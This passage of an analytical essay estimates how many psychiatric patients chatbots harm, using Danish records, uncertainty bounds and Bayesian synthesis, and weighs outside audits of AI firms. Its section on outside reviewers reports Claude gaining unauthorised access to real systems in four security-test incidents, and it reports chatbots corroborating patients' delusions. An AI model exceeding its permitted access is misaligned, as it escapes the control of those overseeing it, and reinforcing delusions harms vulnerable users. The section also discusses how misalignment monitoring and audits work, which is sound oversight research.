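| At most half of the patients used a chatbot | 0.07% | 50% |
| Users whose notes omit the chatbot came to harm no more often than those whose notes mention it (30%) | 0.07% | 15% |

The limit of one half is a guess. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage at Psych Congress Elevate* reports an estimate that 48.7% of US adults with mental health conditions had used language models for psychiatric support in the past year. The share who used chatbots for any purpose would be higher, but the Danish data begin before ChatGPT existed, when the share must have been far lower. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital,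 notes that estimates for clinical populations are largely absent.

The third assumption is plausible because staff have more reason to write down harmful use than harmless use. It would fail if the patients in most trouble were also the most secretive.

Stronger assumptions give narrower answers that are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. An upper bound of 15% is no use for planning a service, but it shows that the notes alone cannot rule out harm to one patient in ten.

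### From 38 patients to a range

A narrower estimate requires a guess about each step between the recorded count and the true one. The target here is the number of the 53,974 Danish patients who came to psychiatric harm that would not have happened without a chatbot:

attributable cases = recorded cases × p × a / (s × r)

The letters stand for the shares in the table below. The ranges in every row but the first are illustrative judgements, and other analysts could reasonably choose different ones.

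| Quantity | Assumed range | Reason | High end divided by low end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded cases | 27 to 52 | Chance variation around 38 | 1.9 |
| p: share of recorded cases that the raters judged correctly | 70% to 95% | The notes are brief and the criteria broad | 1.4 |
| s: share of relevant notes that the keyword search found | 60% to 90% | 13 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases did not match "ChatGPT" | 1.5 |
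| r: share of cases in which a clinician learned of the chatbot's role and wrote it down | 5% to 50% | Staff did not systematically ask | 10 |
| a: share of true cases that would not have happened without the chatbot | 10% to 80% | The researchers could not observe what would have happened otherwise | 8 |

Choosing the end of every range that lowers the estimate gives 4 cases, and choosing the opposite ends gives about 1,300. It is unlikely that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and each range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the ratios combine as follows:

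√((ln 1.9)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 8)²) ≈ 3.2, and e^3.2 ≈ 25

The combined range runs from about 15 to 370 patients, or 0.03% to 0.7% of the total, so the high end is about 25 times the low end. The low end is below the 38 recorded cases because some of those patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

Uncertainty about the recording share, r, widens the range the most. If the analyst knew r exactly, the high end would be nine times the low end. Knowing a exactly would reduce the ratio to 12, while knowing any one of the other three would leave it at 23 or more. A study with ten times as many recorded cases would also leave it at about 23, so searching more hospitals in the same way would hardly help. The Danish group's leader, Østergaard, fears the problem is more common than most people think, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness,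 study warns*. That fits an r well below 100%, but it doesn't show whether r is closer to 5% or 50%.

The errors may not be independent. Staff who ask about chatbots more often may also blame them more readily, which would raise r and lower a. Both changes reduce the estimate, and the opposite changes increase it, so the true range would be wider than 15 to 370. The range also covers only patients in one region's psychiatric service. Extending it to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would require an assumption about people who never see a psychiatrist, and these notes contain no evidence about them.

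### Bayesian synthesis

A Bayesian analysis can combine such a range with other sources, provided that the analyst states how wrong each source might be. For each source:

log(observed rate) = log(true rate) + bias + chance error

Before combining the data, the analyst gives each bias a prior, a probability distribution over how large the bias might plausibly be. The calculation then gives more weight to sources with smaller expected errors.

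For example, if we leave out *a*, the assumptions above imply that chatbot use seemed to play a part, decisive or not, for about 77 to 890 patients, or 0.14% to 1.7%. Suppose one clinic in the region volunteers to ask all of its 2,000 patients about the same period and finds 12 affected, or 0.6%. Chance alone gives a range of about 0.34% to 1.06%. But a clinic that volunteers may treat unusual patients, so the analyst allows for a bias of up to a factor of two in either direction, which widens the clinic's range to between 0.25% and 1.5%.

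Combining the two sources gives a range of 0.27% to 1.15%. Without the bias term, the range would be 0.35% to 0.97%, but it would look more precise only because the analyst had ignored a known bias. Including ten times as many patients from clinics that volunteered would narrow the combined range only slightly, reducing the ratio of its upper to lower bound from 4.2 to 3.4, because the bias would remain.

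Sources that share a bias, such as the Stanford and King's College London studies that both relied on the Human Line Project, should share a bias term. Analysts can seldom estimate the size of a bias from the data without a validation study, so the result also depends on the priors. They should publish the result under several sets of priors, including some chosen by people who disagree with them.

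### Studies that would narrow the range

Routine questions about chatbots would help most in clinics, because they would reduce the uncertainty about r. In Aarhus University's press release, Østergaard urges clinicians to discuss chatbot use with their patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests asking which models patients use, for what purpose and how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. A standard set of such questions would also make hospitals' counts comparable.

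A health service could learn more by randomly choosing which clinics start asking first. If clinics that asked found 12 affected patients per 2,000 and the others recorded two per 2,000, r at the others would be about 17%, assuming that asking uncovered every case. Growing chatbot use would not distort the comparison because it would affect both groups alike. The German survey shows that researchers can question patients directly, but a single survey cannot measure how many cases ordinary notes miss unless someone also checks the notes.

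Linking chat logs to health records would help estimate a, the attributable share, by showing whether chatbot use or symptoms came first. UCSF and Stanford planned a study to do this for patients with mental illness. It was due to begin in 2026, according to López González. Because everyone in the study is already ill, it cannot measure how often users fall ill.

Measuring that would require a random sample of users who agreed to link their accounts to their records. Denmark would be a good place for this, since residents have a personal number that connects their health records. The sample would have to be large. If chatbots had no effect, 100,000 linked users would have only about 27 first psychotic episodes a year, at the combined incidence that Jongsma and colleagues found.

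A probability survey could ask about chatbot use and hospital stays, then invite respondents to donate their logs. Researchers could then adjust for some of the differences between people who donate and people who decline. The survey could also ask people who had been ill whether they told a doctor about the chatbot, which would provide a second estimate of part of r. No such study seems to be under way.

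No provider seems to have invited outsiders to label a random sample of its logs for signs of psychosis. Independent clinicians could read the histories of some flagged users and some unflagged ones, then publish the classifier's sensitivity and specificity along with a corrected prevalence. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones because its tools change. If the clinicians also applied the old and new definitions to the same sample, outsiders could tell a change in users from a change in method.

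### What outside reviewers have checked

The closest precedents concern a different risk, that of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, meaning that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reviewers might likewise need private evidence to see weaknesses in a company's figures on distressed users.

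But the October review was lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it did neither. Reviewers who see only a company's report can check its reasoning but not its counts. If a classifier missed half of all cases, the report would give half the true number, and reviewers might see no sign of the error.

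METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, and METR may comment publicly on whether those redactions were justified.

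Access to more data has allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic on specific points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside review can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

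Preparing data for outsiders can reveal gaps before they begin their work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, staff discovered a further set of transcripts that the search had missed, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

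The wider scan is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is a weak test of sensitivity. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. No classifier could have corrected the original error, because the missing transcripts were never in the pool. A study of distressed users could make the same mistake by leaving out deleted chats or those from a separate app, so outside reviewers need to check how a provider assembled its sample as well as how it labelled it.

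Under the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. None of the dated commitments mentions measuring harm among users, so an auditor could fulfil the accord without examining any estimate like the 0.07%.

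Critics doubt that such arrangements can work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its authority, and that its people have close social ties to AI companies. METR itself acknowledges those ties. Anthropic's independence criteria rule out holding shares in the company, but an accountant would also have to step aside over some personal relationships. For user harm, a health agency or a university could address this by choosing the clinicians who label the sample, who would be paid from a fund that no single provider controls.

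Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that auditing is premature when nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk. She is writing about loss of control over AI, and the objection applies less to counting distressed users, because statisticians have known for decades how to sample a population and correct for a classifier's mistakes. The definition is still unsettled, since clinicians may disagree about which messages suggest psychosis. Cotra would prefer to publish the evidence instead of asking the public to trust an auditor's judgement. That would suit this case well, because a provider could publish its definitions, sample sizes, error rates and counts without revealing any conversation.

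### Privacy and commercial objections

Reading users' conversations is a serious intrusion, especially when the conversations are about suicide or psychosis, and people who expect strangers to read their chats may stop confiding in anyone. Removing names does not solve the problem, and linking the chats to medical records makes it worse.

Medical researchers are already allowed similar intrusions under strict conditions. Danish authorities let the researchers search psychiatric notes without asking each patient for consent, but the law bars them from sharing the data. Outside clinicians could work under comparable rules, reading a limited sample on the provider's premises and taking away only totals. Differential privacy could protect those totals with little loss of accuracy. Linkage should require consent, even though people who agree will differ from those who refuse. Worst-case bounds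 can show how much the refusals might change the estimate.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep evidence private. Anthropic argues that some safety information, such as details of computing power and training, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is a good reason to withhold the exact rules of a classifier that detects cyberattacks, because attackers could use them to evade it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the error rate of a classifier that detects signs of psychosis, because that rate reveals nothing about how to build a model.

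A company may worry more about headlines and lawsuits. Honest measurement can currently make a provider look worse than its competitors. If two chatbots had the same number of users in distress, and one company's classifier found 90% of them while the other's found 45%, the first company would report twice as many, even with no false alarms. Voluntary disclosure therefore gives companies a reason not to look too closely. Requiring all large providers to publish estimates corrected for sensitivity and specificity, using the same definitions and outside labels, would remove much of the disadvantage of measuring honestly.
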